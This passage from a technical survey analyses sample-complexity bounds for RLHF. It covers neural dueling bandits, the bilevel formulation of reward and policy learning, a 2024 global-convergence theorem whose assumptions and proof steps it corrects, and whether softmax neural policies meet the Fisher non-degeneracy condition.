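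The final formula keeps only the highest power of $1/\varepsilon$, which hides the slope constant. In the earlier PG-RLHF example, that constant multiplied the number of comparisons by more than $10^{17}$. Ignoring the other factors, comparisons therefore make up most of the total until $\varepsilon$ falls to about 0.001.

For NN-PG-RLHF, reducing the width error to $\varepsilon$ requires $m$ of order $\varepsilon^{-16}$, so $\sqrt m$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-8}$. The number of comparisons in the stated bound is then exponential in $\varepsilon^{-8}$, which grows faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, with the other constants equal to 1, the factor is about $10^{446}$.

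### Neural dueling bandits

A much better bound is possible for a simpler problem, the contextual dueling bandit, in which the learner receives a context, such as a prompt, picks two of $K$ options and sees which one a person prefers. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) models the reward with a deep, fully connected network of width $m$ in every hidden layer. It trains the network on the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the distance from the initial weights, which are chosen so that the untrained network outputs zero.

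The algorithm NDB-UCB first picks the option with the highest predicted reward. It then picks the option with the highest sum of predicted reward and uncertainty relative to the first option. This uncertainty is large when the difference between the two options' tangent features points in a direction that earlier comparisons did not cover.

The regret bound replaces the number of weights with an effective dimension. For options $i$ and $j$ in round $s$, let $z_{ij}(s)$ be the difference between the gradients of the network's output at its initial weights. Then

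$$\tilde d = \log\det\Big(I + \frac{\kappa}{\lambda m}\sum_{s=1}^T\sum_{i<j} z_{ij}(s)\,z_{ij}(s)^\top\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the true reward differences and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The log-determinant is a sum of $\log(1+e)$ over the eigenvalues $e$ of the scaled sum. A direction in which the features vary a great deal contributes a few units, and a direction in which they barely vary contributes almost nothing. If ten eigenvalues equal 1,000 and a million equal 0.000001, the effective dimension is about 70.

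With high probability the regret after $T$ rounds is of order

$$\Big(\frac{\sqrt{\tilde d}}{\kappa} + B\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}}\Big)\sqrt{T\tilde d},$$

where $B$ measures how complicated the true reward is in terms of the tangent features. Regret here is the shortfall in true reward of the average of the two options shown, with no KL penalty. Rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, so $\kappa$ is at least 0.1. If the effective dimension stayed at 70, the first part of the bound would bring the average shortfall down to 0.1 after about 44 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

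But $\tilde d$ grows with $T$, and the bound is sublinear only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. This is a strong assumption for general inputs, though Verma and colleagues treat it as mild and comparable to the eigenvalue conditions in linear bandits. For ReLU networks with $D$-dimensional inputs, standard worst-case bounds on quantities of this kind grow as $T^{(D-1)/D}$, which is faster than $\sqrt T$ when $D$ is above 2. The contexts therefore need simpler structure, such as lying close to a low-dimensional surface.

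The network must also be extremely wide. The error from the linear approximation is of order $m^{-1/6}\,T^{4/3}$, with further factors for depth and the penalty. The proof needs this error to be at most about $1/T$, which requires $m$ of order $T^{14}$. This is polynomial in $T$, as the theorem states, but a thousand comparisons would require a width of $10^{42}$, far beyond any network. Another assumption is that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for all $TK$ context-option pairs is above zero. This fails if the same pair ever appears twice, because two rows of the matrix are then identical and the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

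In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) let the learner choose the context as well. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, asks about the context with the most uncertain pair of options. After $T$ comparisons, it returns the policy that picks the option with the highest predicted reward. They bound the value gap in the worst context by order $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$. Again ignoring constants, an effective dimension of 70 would require about 7,000 comparisons for a gap of 0.1. The bound improves on those of earlier active methods by a factor of about $\sqrt{\tilde d\log T}$.

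The faster rate depends on a theorem that uncertainty shrinks in every direction as comparisons accumulate. The theorem assumes an *upper* bound on how much the features vary in each round. A learner that compared the same pair every time would satisfy that condition and learn nothing about other pairs, so the argument needs a lower bound instead. For a very wide network with finitely many contexts and options, that lower bound would be zero, because moving the weights in most directions changes none of the available comparisons. The earlier regret bound does not rely on this step.

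Neither algorithm has a policy network, a reference policy or a KL penalty. Each searches a finite list for the option that its reward network rates highest, so the analysis doesn't have to show that gradient steps on a policy converge. This works for a recommender system with a short list of films, but not for text generation, because the required width grows with the number of options. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ different 50-token answers. Verma and colleagues point out that their bound on errors in predicted reward differences also applies to the reward model in RLHF, but it would have to be combined with a separate proof for the policy step.

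### Features that training never changes

All these proofs rely on keeping the network from learning new features. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, each with initial weights of length 1, a total movement of $R = 1$ typically shifts each neuron's weights by 1%. Each neuron responds to almost the same inputs after training as before, so training only adjusts how much each random feature counts. These fixed features are rich enough to solve the three-answer problem, but they can be very inefficient when the reward depends on something specific.

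Suppose an input has 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, and the reward is a cubic function of a single weighted sum of them. If the weights were known, the problem would be one-dimensional. Random tangent features treat all directions alike, so a linear fit on them has to cover all cubic functions of 1,000 variables. These have about 170 million cubic terms, and the fit needs a number of samples of a similar order. A network that can rotate its neurons toward the relevant direction may need far fewer.

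Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse a reward model that does this, for a reward that depends on one hidden direction of a Gaussian input. The first layer learns the direction from samples weighted by an exponential of their reward, and a ridge regression then fits the output layer. This weighting matches RLHF's closed-form policy, which exponentiates the learned reward, so errors matter most where the reward is high. The weighting also changes the strength of the first layer's signal about the hidden direction. The model learns from numerical rewards in two separate stages, so the analysis does not cover a loop in which each new policy determines the next comparisons.

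Fine-tuning a language model differs from both settings because training starts from pretrained weights. The tangent features at those weights already encode much about text, so a small change in the weights may be enough to learn people's preferences. That makes a linear approximation more plausible in practice than one would expect from the widths above. But the theorems do not cover this case, because their approximation arguments rely on initial weights drawn independently at random.

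## A 2024 theorem on global convergence with neural reward and policy

The proofs for wide networks guarantee convergence by keeping the features almost fixed. In a 2024 paper, Gaur and colleagues lift that restriction from the reward model and the policy. Both can be any smooth functions of their weights, but the proof assumes that their training objectives have no bad stationary points. Only a third network, which estimates future reward, has to stay near its initial weights. In the abstract, they describe the result as the first proof of global optimality for RLHF with neural networks, although Du and colleagues had bounded the value gap for NN-PG-RLHF earlier that year.

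### RLHF as two nested problems

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, wrote RLHF as a bilevel problem, and the 2024 theorem uses their formulation. Let $\phi$ be the weights of the reward model and $\lambda$ those of the policy. The lower problem is to find the best policy for a given reward, and the upper problem is to find the reward that best predicts people's choices between that policy's outputs:

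$$\max_\phi\ \Phi(\phi) = G\big(\phi,\lambda^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \lambda^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\lambda J(\lambda,\phi).$$

Here $J(\lambda,\phi)$ is the policy's expected reward minus any KL penalty, and $G(\phi,\lambda)$ is the expected log-likelihood of labellers' choices between two outputs drawn from policy $\lambda$.

Ordinary RLHF fits the reward model as if the comparisons were fixed, so it follows only $\nabla_\phi G$. But a change in the reward also changes the best policy, and so changes which outputs people compare. By the chain rule, the full gradient has a second term. To find it, differentiate the condition $\nabla_\lambda J = 0$, which holds at the best policy. This gives

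$$\nabla\Phi = \nabla_\phi G - \nabla^2_{\phi\lambda}J\,\big[\nabla^2_{\lambda\lambda}J\big]^{-1}\nabla_\lambda G .$$

The two-answer problem shows what the second term does. Let $\phi$ be the fitted reward difference, with a true difference of 1 and $\beta = 1$. At $\phi = 1$, the fit to any fixed set of comparisons is perfect, so the first term is zero, but the second is $-0.020$. Raising $\phi$ makes the policy favour the better answer more strongly, so the two sampled answers are more often identical. When they are identical, each is chosen with probability 50%, which gives a log-likelihood of $-0.69$. When they differ, the expected log-likelihood is higher, at $-0.58$. The full gradient therefore points towards a smaller reward difference, and $\Phi$ peaks at $\phi \approx 0.8$, below the true value of 1.

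This formula requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which has $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries for a policy with 7 billion weights. Chakraborty and colleagues assume access to exact derivatives and a unique best policy, which they say requires a tabular or softmax policy. Under a PL condition on the lower problem, they prove that the average squared gradient of $\Phi$ after $T$ reward updates is of order $1/T$. This shows convergence to a stationary point but does not bound the number of samples needed.

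Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoid the inverse by using the closed-form optimum. As in DPO, they replace each reward by $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which merges the two levels into one objective:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

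Its gradient is the usual DPO gradient plus a term that accounts for how changing the policy changes the answers it samples. In the two-answer problem, that extra term is the same $-0.020$. The reduction is exact only if the policy class contains the closed-form optimum for every reward under consideration, and a neural-network policy class may not. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same objective and optimises it against the worst labeller within a set distance of the assumed one.

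### Replacing second derivatives with a difference

The 2024 theorem keeps the two levels and uses a penalty method from Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *On Penalty Methods for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization and First-Order Stochastic Approximation*. Written for maximisation, the method replaces $\Phi$ with

$$\Phi_\sigma(\phi) = \max_\lambda\Big\{G(\phi,\lambda) - \frac{J(\lambda^*(\phi),\phi) - J(\lambda,\phi)}{\sigma}\Big\}.$$

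The policy may now fall short of the best one if that improves the fit, but each unit of shortfall costs $1/\sigma$. (This $\sigma$ is a small positive number and has nothing to do with the logistic function.) Let $\lambda^*_\sigma$ be the policy that maximises $J + \sigma G$. Then

$$\nabla\Phi_\sigma(\phi) = \nabla_\phi G(\phi,\lambda^*_\sigma) + \frac{\nabla_\phi J(\lambda^*_\sigma,\phi) - \nabla_\phi J(\lambda^*,\phi)}{\sigma}.$$

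The formula contains only first derivatives. The algorithm trains a second policy with a slightly different objective and measures how far it moves, instead of calculating how the first policy would respond.

In the two-answer problem, $\nabla_\phi J$ is the probability of the better answer. With $\sigma = 0.1$, that probability is 0.7311 for the first policy and 0.7291 for the second. The difference divided by 0.1 is $-0.0200$, close to the exact $-0.0202$. With $\sigma = 1$, the estimate is $-0.0189$, about 6% off. A smaller $\sigma$ gives a more accurate estimate but requires measuring a smaller difference. Estimating the gradient to within 10% from independently sampled answers takes about 110,000 answers from each policy at $\sigma = 1$ and about ten million at $\sigma = 0.1$.

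Kwon and colleagues prove that $\nabla\Phi_\sigma$ differs from $\nabla\Phi$ by at most order $\sigma/\mu^3$. The constant $\mu$ comes from an error-bound condition, closely related to the PL inequality, that requires any policy with a small gradient to be close to an optimal one. This condition must hold for $J + \sigma G$ at every small $\sigma$. The factor $1/\mu^3$ grows quickly as $\mu$ shrinks and is 1,000 at $\mu = 0.1$.

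Some condition like this is needed because $\Phi$ may otherwise have no gradient. In the two-answer problem without a KL penalty, for example, the best policy jumps from always giving one answer to always giving the other as the fitted difference passes zero.

### The algorithm

The algorithm keeps two copies of the policy, $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$. Each of its $T$ rounds begins with $K$ repetitions of four steps:

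1. Sample $B$ pairs of trajectories from the current policy and ask people to compare them. Also record $n$ single steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward from the current reward model and the next state.
2. Train a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a state.
3. Move $\lambda$ in the direction that increases $J$, using the critic's estimates.
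4. Move $\lambda'$ in the direction that increases $J + \sigma G$.

The algorithm then samples new pairs and comparisons, estimates $\nabla\Phi_\sigma$ from the two policies, and updates the reward weights. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

The critic learns in $J_c$ passes. Each pass starts from random Gaussian weights and freezes the previous pass's network $Q_{\text{old}}$. It then takes $L$ gradient steps towards the targets

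$$r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{old}}(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma < 1$ discounts future reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action the policy samples there. After every step the algorithm projects the weights back to within $1/(1-\gamma)$ of their initial values, as in the neural tangent proofs. The critic for that pass is the average of the $L$ sets of weights.

Every update to the policies and the reward model has a length fixed in advance, regardless of the size of the estimated gradient. The $t$-th reward update moves the weights by $7/(2t\sqrt{\mu_1})$, where $\mu_1$ is the gradient-domination constant of $\Phi$. The policy updates use similar constants, and in practice nobody knows any of them.

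The printed algorithm needs two corrections. First, step 4 multiplies the gradient of $J$ by $\sigma$, but the factor belongs on $G$. In the two-answer problem with $\sigma = 0.1$, this mistake lowers the second policy's probability of the better answer to 0.62 and gives a gradient of $-1.14$ instead of $-0.02$. *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains a corrected version. Second, the algorithm trains the critic only on samples from $\lambda$, but the second policy needs its own samples. Adding them about doubles the number of samples needed without changing the rate.

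A more important change is that the formulas for $G$ score each comparison by the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues use its logarithm. Without the logarithm, $\Phi$ peaks in the two-answer problem at a fitted difference of 1.32, no matter how strongly labellers prefer the better answer.

### What the theorem assumes

**Assumption 1** requires both objectives being maximised, the upper objective $\Phi$ and $J + \sigma G$, to satisfy weak gradient domination and have gradients that change at a bounded rate. For $\Phi$, weak gradient domination means $\sqrt{\mu_1}\,(\Phi^* - \Phi(\phi)) \le \|\nabla\Phi(\phi)\|$, and the condition for $J + \sigma G$ is the same with a constant $\mu_2$. The reward class must also contain the maximiser of $\Phi$, and the sampled gradients of $G$ must have bounded variance. The theorem lists only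 Assumptions 2 to 5, but its proof uses Assumption 1 throughout.

The global convergence claimed in the paper's title depends on gradient domination of $\Phi$. This inequality fails even in the two-answer problem with the log-likelihood score unless the reward weights are restricted, because $\Phi$ has a local minimum at a fitted difference of about 3.4. Beyond that point, following the gradient makes the fitted difference grow without limit.

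**Assumption 2** requires the policy's score function $\nabla_\lambda\log\pi_\lambda(a\mid s)$ to be at most $M_g$ in length and to change at a bounded rate. The reward model's gradient must satisfy the same two conditions. The assumption also includes Fisher non-degeneracy,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\lambda\,\nabla\log\pi_\lambda^\top\big] \succcurlyeq \mu_f I ,$$

so every direction in weight space must change the action probabilities by a minimum amount.

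**Assumption 3** says that a policy with nearly optimal reward has nearly optimal weights:

$$\|\lambda - \lambda^*\| \le L'\,\big|J(\lambda,\phi) - J(\lambda^*,\phi)\big| .$$

A smooth $J$ cannot satisfy this near an interior maximum, because the gap in $J$ there shrinks with the square of the distance.

**Assumption 4** concerns the advantage $A(s,a)$, the amount by which an action beats the policy's average in that state. A linear function of the score function must approximate it:

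$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(A(s,a) - (1-\gamma)\,w^*\!\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\lambda(a\mid s)\big)^2\big] \le \epsilon_{\text{bias}} .$$

The average is over the states and actions of the best policy, and $w^*$ is the natural policy gradient.

**Assumption 5** requires the critic's class of networks to approximate its own training targets with a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$.

Assumptions 2 and 4 together give weak gradient domination for the lower problem, so the proof does not have to assume it there. A standard identity equates the gap in $J$ with the average advantage over the best policy's states and actions, divided by $1-\gamma$. Assumption 4 replaces the advantage with a linear function of the score. Fisher non-degeneracy limits the length of $w^*$ to $\|\nabla J\|/\mu_f$. The result is

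$$J(\lambda^*,\phi) - J(\lambda,\phi) \le \frac{M_g}{\mu_f}\,\|\nabla_\lambda J\| + \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $M_g = 1$, $\mu_f = 0.01$ and the gradient has length 0.001, the gap is at most 0.1 plus the second term, which training cannot remove.

### The bound and its cost

With logarithmic factors and constants omitted, the theorem bounds the squared gap in the upper objective after $T$ rounds by

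$$(\Phi^* - \Phi_T)^2 \lesssim \frac1{T^2} + \frac1{\sigma^2K^2} + \frac1{\sigma^2n} + \frac1B + \sigma^2 + \epsilon_{\text{bias}} + \epsilon_{\text{approx}}^2 + m^{-1/6}D^7 ,$$

where $m$ is the critic's width and $D$ its number of layers. The first five terms depend on how the algorithm is run, and the table shows the settings that reduce each of them to $\varepsilon$.

| Term | Source of the error | Setting | At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
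|---|---|---|---|
| $1/T^2$ | Too few reward updates | $T = \varepsilon^{-1/2}$ | 10 |
| $\sigma^2$ | Using $\Phi_\sigma$ in place of $\Phi$ | $\sigma = \varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.1 |
| $1/(\sigma^2K^2)$ | Too few policy updates per round | $K = \varepsilon^{-1}$ | 100 |
| $1/(\sigma^2n)$ | Too few samples per policy update | $n = \varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| $1/B$ | Too few comparisons | $B = \varepsilon^{-1}$ | 100 |
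| $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ | Advantages not linear in the score function | None | Fixed |
| $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}^2$ | A critic class that cannot match its targets | None | Fixed |
| $m^{-1/6}D^7$ | A critic of finite width | Larger $m$ | Depends on the critic |

The total number of samples is

$$nKT + BKT = \varepsilon^{-2-1-1/2} + \varepsilon^{-1-1-1/2} = \varepsilon^{-7/2} + \varepsilon^{-5/2}.$$

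The first part gives the paper's rate of $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$. The second counts human comparisons, which make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the first. Truncating trajectories adds an error that shrinks exponentially with their length, so truncation changes the total only by a logarithmic factor.

Since $\varepsilon$ bounds the *squared* gap, reducing the gap to $\delta$ requires $\varepsilon = \delta^2$, which takes $\delta^{-7}$ samples, including $\delta^{-5}$ comparisons. For a gap of 0.1, that is ten million samples, including 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Substituting 0.1 for $\varepsilon$ in $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$ would wrongly give about 3,200 samples. The comparisons would have to be collected in about a thousand successive batches of 100, one after every policy update.

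A gap of 0.1 in $\Phi$ can also be a weak guarantee. In the two-answer problem, a reward model that rates both answers equally is within 0.05 of the maximum under either the log-likelihood or the probability score. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take $10^{14}$ samples. The gap in $\Phi$ measures how well the reward model predicts choices between its own policy's outputs, whereas Du and colleagues bound the gap in value.

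The last term is very large for any realistic critic. At a width of 4,096, $m^{-1/6}$ is $\tfrac14$, so the term is 32 with two layers and 2.5 million with ten. Reducing the term to 0.01 requires a width of about $4\times10^{24}$ for a two-layer critic and $10^{54}$ for a ten-layer critic. Doubling the number of layers multiplies the term by 128, and offsetting that takes about four trillion times the width. The theorem has no such term for the policy or reward network, whose architectures affect the result only through its assumptions.

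### How the proof works

The proof first tracks the gap $\delta_t = \Phi^* - \Phi(\phi_t)$ over the reward updates. Let $e_t$ be the error in the estimated gradient. If $e_t$ is less than half as long as the true gradient, the update still makes at least a third of the progress that a perfectly aimed step would make, to first order. Otherwise the true gradient is at most twice as long as $e_t$, so a badly aimed step can do only limited harm. Combining the two cases with gradient domination gives

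$$\delta_{t+1} \le \Big(1 - \frac{7}{6t}\Big)\delta_t + \frac{8\eta_t}{3}\,\|e_t\| + \alpha_1\eta_t^2, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{7}{2t\sqrt{\mu_1}},$$

where $\alpha_1$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. Applying this inequality repeatedly leaves three contributions to the final gap: the initial gap, the gradient errors and the squared step lengths. The first shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$, and the second is of the order of the average gradient error.

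For the third, the printed proof uses the inequality $\sum_{k=1}^t 1/k^2 \le 1/t$, which is false for every $t$ above 1. At $t = 100$, the left side is 1.63 and the right side is 0.01. If the sum entered the bound with full weight, the bound would never fall below a positive constant.

The conclusion survives because later updates shrink the effect of earlier ones. The factors $1 - 7/(6k)$ multiply the contribution of update $k$ by about $(k/t)^{7/6}$, which the printed proof discards. Keeping it gives

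$$\sum_{k=1}^t \Big(\frac kt\Big)^{7/6}\frac1{k^2} = t^{-7/6}\sum_{k=1}^t k^{-5/6} \approx \frac6t ,$$

so the contribution is of order $1/t$, as the theorem requires.

The proof then bounds the gradient error. One part of this error is the difference between $\nabla\Phi_\sigma$ and $\nabla\Phi$, which is of order $\sigma$. Gaur and colleagues take this bound from earlier work without verifying the error-bound condition of Kwon and colleagues. The condition would follow from Assumption 3 and gradient domination if $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ were zero and Assumption 3 also held for $J + \sigma G$. The rest of the error comes from imperfectly trained policies and finite samples. Gradient domination bounds each policy's shortfall in its own objective, and Assumption 3 converts that into a bound on the distance between weights. If the distance were instead proportional to the square root of the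 shortfall, as it is near an ordinary smooth maximum, the same calculation would give $\varepsilon^{-13/2}$ samples.

### The missing factor of $1/\sigma$

The gradient estimate divides the difference between two gradients of $J$ by $\sigma$, so it also divides their errors by $\sigma$. The proof keeps that factor for the errors that depend on $K$ and $n$ but drops it for those from $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ and the critic's finite width, although all of them enter through the same two gradients. With the factor restored, the bound is

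$$(\Phi^* - \Phi_T)^2 \lesssim \frac1{T^2} + \frac1B + \sigma^2 + \frac1{\sigma^2}\Big(\frac1{K^2} + \frac1n + \epsilon_{\text{bias}} + \epsilon_{\text{approx}}^2 + m^{-1/6}D^7\Big).$$

The approximation floor now grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. If $c$ is the sum of its three terms, the bound is at least $\sigma^2 + c/\sigma^2$ however much data the algorithm collects. This is smallest at $\sigma^2 = \sqrt c$, where it equals $2\sqrt c$. If $c = 0.0001$, the printed bound on the gap in $\Phi$ can fall to about 0.01, but the corrected bound cannot go below about 0.14. Setting $\sigma^2 = \varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero, as the printed rate suggests, would make the corrected bound infinite. The errors of the two policies might partly cancel because the policies are trained similarly, but the proof does not show that they do.

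The correction also increases the width the theorem requires. For a squared gap of 0.01, a two-layer critic would need a width of about $4\times10^{36}$ instead of $4\times10^{24}$.

A smaller mistake in the proof affects the number of trajectories. In the proof, the sampling error in $\nabla_\phi J$ shrinks like $1/B$, but the error of an average of $B$ random trajectories shrinks like $1/\sqrt B$. Dividing the correct error by $\sigma$ and squaring it adds a term of order $1/(\sigma^2B)$, which stays constant under the paper's settings. Using $\varepsilon^{-2}$ trajectories for this gradient fixes the problem. The algorithm computes the gradient only once per round and needs no human labels for it, so the total remains $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$.

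### What the rate can be compared with

In their comparison table, Gaur and colleagues list their $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$ alongside the $\varepsilon^{-18}$ they attribute to Du and colleagues. The two exponents refer to different quantities, so the next table restates both, along with those of the two works the theorem builds on, for an unsquared error of $\delta$.

| Work | What is at most $\delta$ | Cost, ignoring constants | Main conditions |
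|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, PG-RLHF | Value gap, apart from the transfer error | $\delta^{-18}$ samples, including $\delta^{-12}$ comparisons | Linear reward, log-linear policy |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Gradient of $\Phi$ | $\delta^{-2}$ reward updates with exact derivatives | PL condition, unique best policy |
| Kwon and colleagues | Gradient of a general bilevel objective | $\delta^{-7}$ noisy gradients | Error-bound condition, unbiased gradients |
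| Gaur and colleagues (2024) | Gap in $\Phi$, apart from the floor | $\delta^{-7}$ samples, including $\delta^{-5}$ comparisons | Assumptions 1 to 5 |

The improvement over PG-RLHF is therefore from 18 to 7, not from 18 to 3.5, and the 2024 result has a different target and needs stronger assumptions. Unlike PG-RLHF, the 2024 algorithm has no exploration bonus. It relies on gradient domination to rule out the cases where exploration would be needed.

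The exponent of 7 also matches that of Kwon and colleagues. Under weak gradient domination, a gradient of length $\delta$ implies a gap of at most $\delta/\sqrt{\mu_1}$, so their general result would already give $\delta^{-7}$ if unbiased gradients were available. They are not available in reinforcement learning because the critic's estimates are biased. The 2024 proof adds a treatment of that bias, and the missing factor of $1/\sigma$ matters in this part of the proof. Later papers report lower exponents. The 2025 paper by Gaur and colleagues reports $\varepsilon^{-3}$ under a PL condition, and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) reports $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for the average squared gradient.

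The 2024 theorem's formula also has no explicit exponential dependence on the reward range, which Mingyu Chen and colleagues set out to avoid, but the dependence can enter through the gradient-domination constant $\mu_1$. When one answer is much better than another, $\Phi$ changes little with the reward weights, so $\mu_1$ can be exponentially small. Both the step sizes and the final bound contain its inverse.

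## Whether neural networks satisfy the assumptions

Ordinary neural networks violate several of the 2024 theorem's assumptions about the policy and reward model. Some violations come from redundant weights, and a modified proof could allow for those. The more serious ones come from places in weight space where changing some of the weights has no effect on the policy.

### Redundant weights and the Fisher matrix

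Fisher non-degeneracy requires that for every unit vector $v$ in weight space,

$$v^\top F(\lambda)\,v = \mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\lambda(a\mid s))^2\big] \ge \mu_f .$$

The middle expression measures how fast the log-probabilities change as the weights move along $v$. If moving along some direction $v$ leaves every probability unchanged, the expression is zero for that $v$ and the Fisher matrix $F$ is singular.

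A language model's output layer has thousands of directions in which the weights can change without changing the policy. The layer has a row $u_a$ for each token $a$, and the token's score is $u_a\cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the text so far. Adding the same vector $c$ to every row adds $c\cdot h$ to every score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If $h$ has 4,096 entries, $F$ therefore has at least 4,096 zero eigenvalues at every setting of the weights.

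This argument applies only if the output matrix is untied, meaning that the model does not also use it to encode input tokens. Tying the matrices leaves the other redundancies in place. Rescaling the query and key weights as described earlier still does not change the network's output, nor does doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it.

Exact redundancies among the parameters are harmless. Moving along a redundant direction changes no probability, so it doesn't change expected reward, and the gradient has no component in that direction. The proof uses $F$ only to bound the natural gradient $w^* = F^\dagger\nabla J$, and the pseudo-inverse $F^\dagger$ maps directions with zero eigenvalues to zero. The smallest *nonzero* eigenvalue could therefore replace $\mu_f$ if it stayed above a positive constant throughout training.

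No positive lower bound on the nonzero eigenvalues holds over all weights. When every weight out of a neuron is zero, the weights into it have no effect on the output. When the outgoing weights are close to zero, the incoming weights have a tiny effect, so the corresponding eigenvalues are tiny but not zero. Fine-tuning can start at a point where some weights have no effect. For example, low-rank adapters add the product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and one of the two usually starts at zero, so the other initially has no effect on the output.

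A softmax policy also becomes less sensitive to its parameters as it becomes more certain. If it gives the better of two answers with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$, its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy gives the better answer 99.995% of the time, so its Fisher information is about 0.000045. The factor $M_g/\mu_f$ that converts a gradient into a value gap is then about 22,000.

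The number of weights imposes a further limit. The eigenvalues of $F$ sum to $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\log\pi_\lambda\|^2$, which is at most $M_g^2$. With $d$ weights, the smallest eigenvalue is therefore at most $M_g^2/d$, and

$$\frac{M_g}{\mu_f} \ge \frac{d}{M_g}.$$

For a policy with 7 billion weights and $M_g = 1$, the factor is at least 7 billion. If $M_g$ grows like $\sqrt d$, as it would if each weight had an effect of order 1, the factor is still at least 84,000. A guaranteed gap of 0.1 would then require a gradient shorter than about 0.000001, even if no direction were redundant.

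### Policies that do satisfy the Fisher condition

The condition has long been used in policy-gradient theory, and it works well for some policies with continuous actions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues defend it as "common and not restrictive" in *An Improved Analysis of (Variance-Reduced) Policy Gradient and Natural Policy Gradient Methods* (2022). Their main example is a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance and a mean that is linear in the weights. Its Fisher matrix does not depend on the weights. According to *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026), the condition holds for such a policy exactly when the covariance matrix of the features is positive definite.

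When a neural network computes the policy's mean, Liu and colleagues require the same full-rank property of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights, at every setting of the weights. They say that a policy usually has fewer parameters than the action has dimensions, but this is rarely true of a neural network. When there are more parameters than action dimensions, averaging over many states can still give a full-rank matrix, but not at weight settings where all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero.

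*Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods*, by Fatkhullin, Barakat and colleagues (2023), is the closest precedent for the 2024 theorem. They prove that, for a known reward, about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ trajectories reduce the expected value gap to $\varepsilon$ plus $2\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}/(1-\gamma)$. They point out that a Gaussian policy violates another assumption, the bound $M_g$ on the score function, because actions far from the mean have arbitrarily large scores. Clipping the actions and bounding the mean fixes this. A Cauchy policy, which has heavier tails, satisfies both conditions without clipping if its features are bounded and have full rank.

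Fatkhullin and colleagues also warn that their global guarantees may not hold for softmax policies, which violate the Fisher condition as they become nearly deterministic. Language models choose tokens with a softmax, so the guarantees may not cover the main application of RLHF. When Fatkhullin and colleagues ran their algorithms with a softmax policy on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the algorithms behaved similarly to how they had on the other tasks, so they can work where the proof does not apply.

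*Stochastic Second-Order Methods Improve Best-Known Sample Complexity of SGD* (Masiha, He and colleagues, 2022) lists both Gaussian and log-linear policies as satisfying weak gradient domination. With a known reward, its method needs about $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ samples to reduce the value gap to $\varepsilon$, apart from the bias term. But for log-linear policies, the domination constant can be as small as the probability of the best action, as in the tabular case.

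The gradient-domination lemma in the 2024 proof comes from *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021), which extends the Fisher condition to neural softmax policies. This extension requires the network's Jacobian to have full column rank and the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$ to be positive definite, where $\pi$ is the vector of action probabilities. When the network outputs one score per action, that matrix is never positive definite, because multiplying it by a vector of ones gives $\pi - \pi = 0$.

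Fixing one action's score at zero solves this problem. *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments* (2019) does this for log-linear policies and shows that the Fisher matrix is then positive definite if every action has positive probability and the feature covariance is positive definite. The smallest eigenvalue can still be tiny. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, it is $1/50{,}000^2 = 4\times10^{-10}$ for the reduced matrix, and one token with a probability of $10^{-12}$ would push it below $10^{-12}$.

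Gaur and colleagues (2026) go further and train only a small number of coordinates, which move all the network's weights along a fixed map. They require a Fisher-type condition in those coordinates, and only at the initial weights. One example, a tanh policy with two hidden layers, meets the condition with constant $\tfrac1{16}$ at any width, but it always has just two trainable coordinates, one for each half of the state space.

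### The conflict with a small bias term

In any state, the score vectors average to zero under the policy, so with $A$ actions they span at most $A-1$ directions. A task with $S$ distinct states therefore gives a Fisher matrix of rank at most $S(A-1)$. The policy in this example distinguishes two kinds of state and has two actions, so the rank is at most 2.

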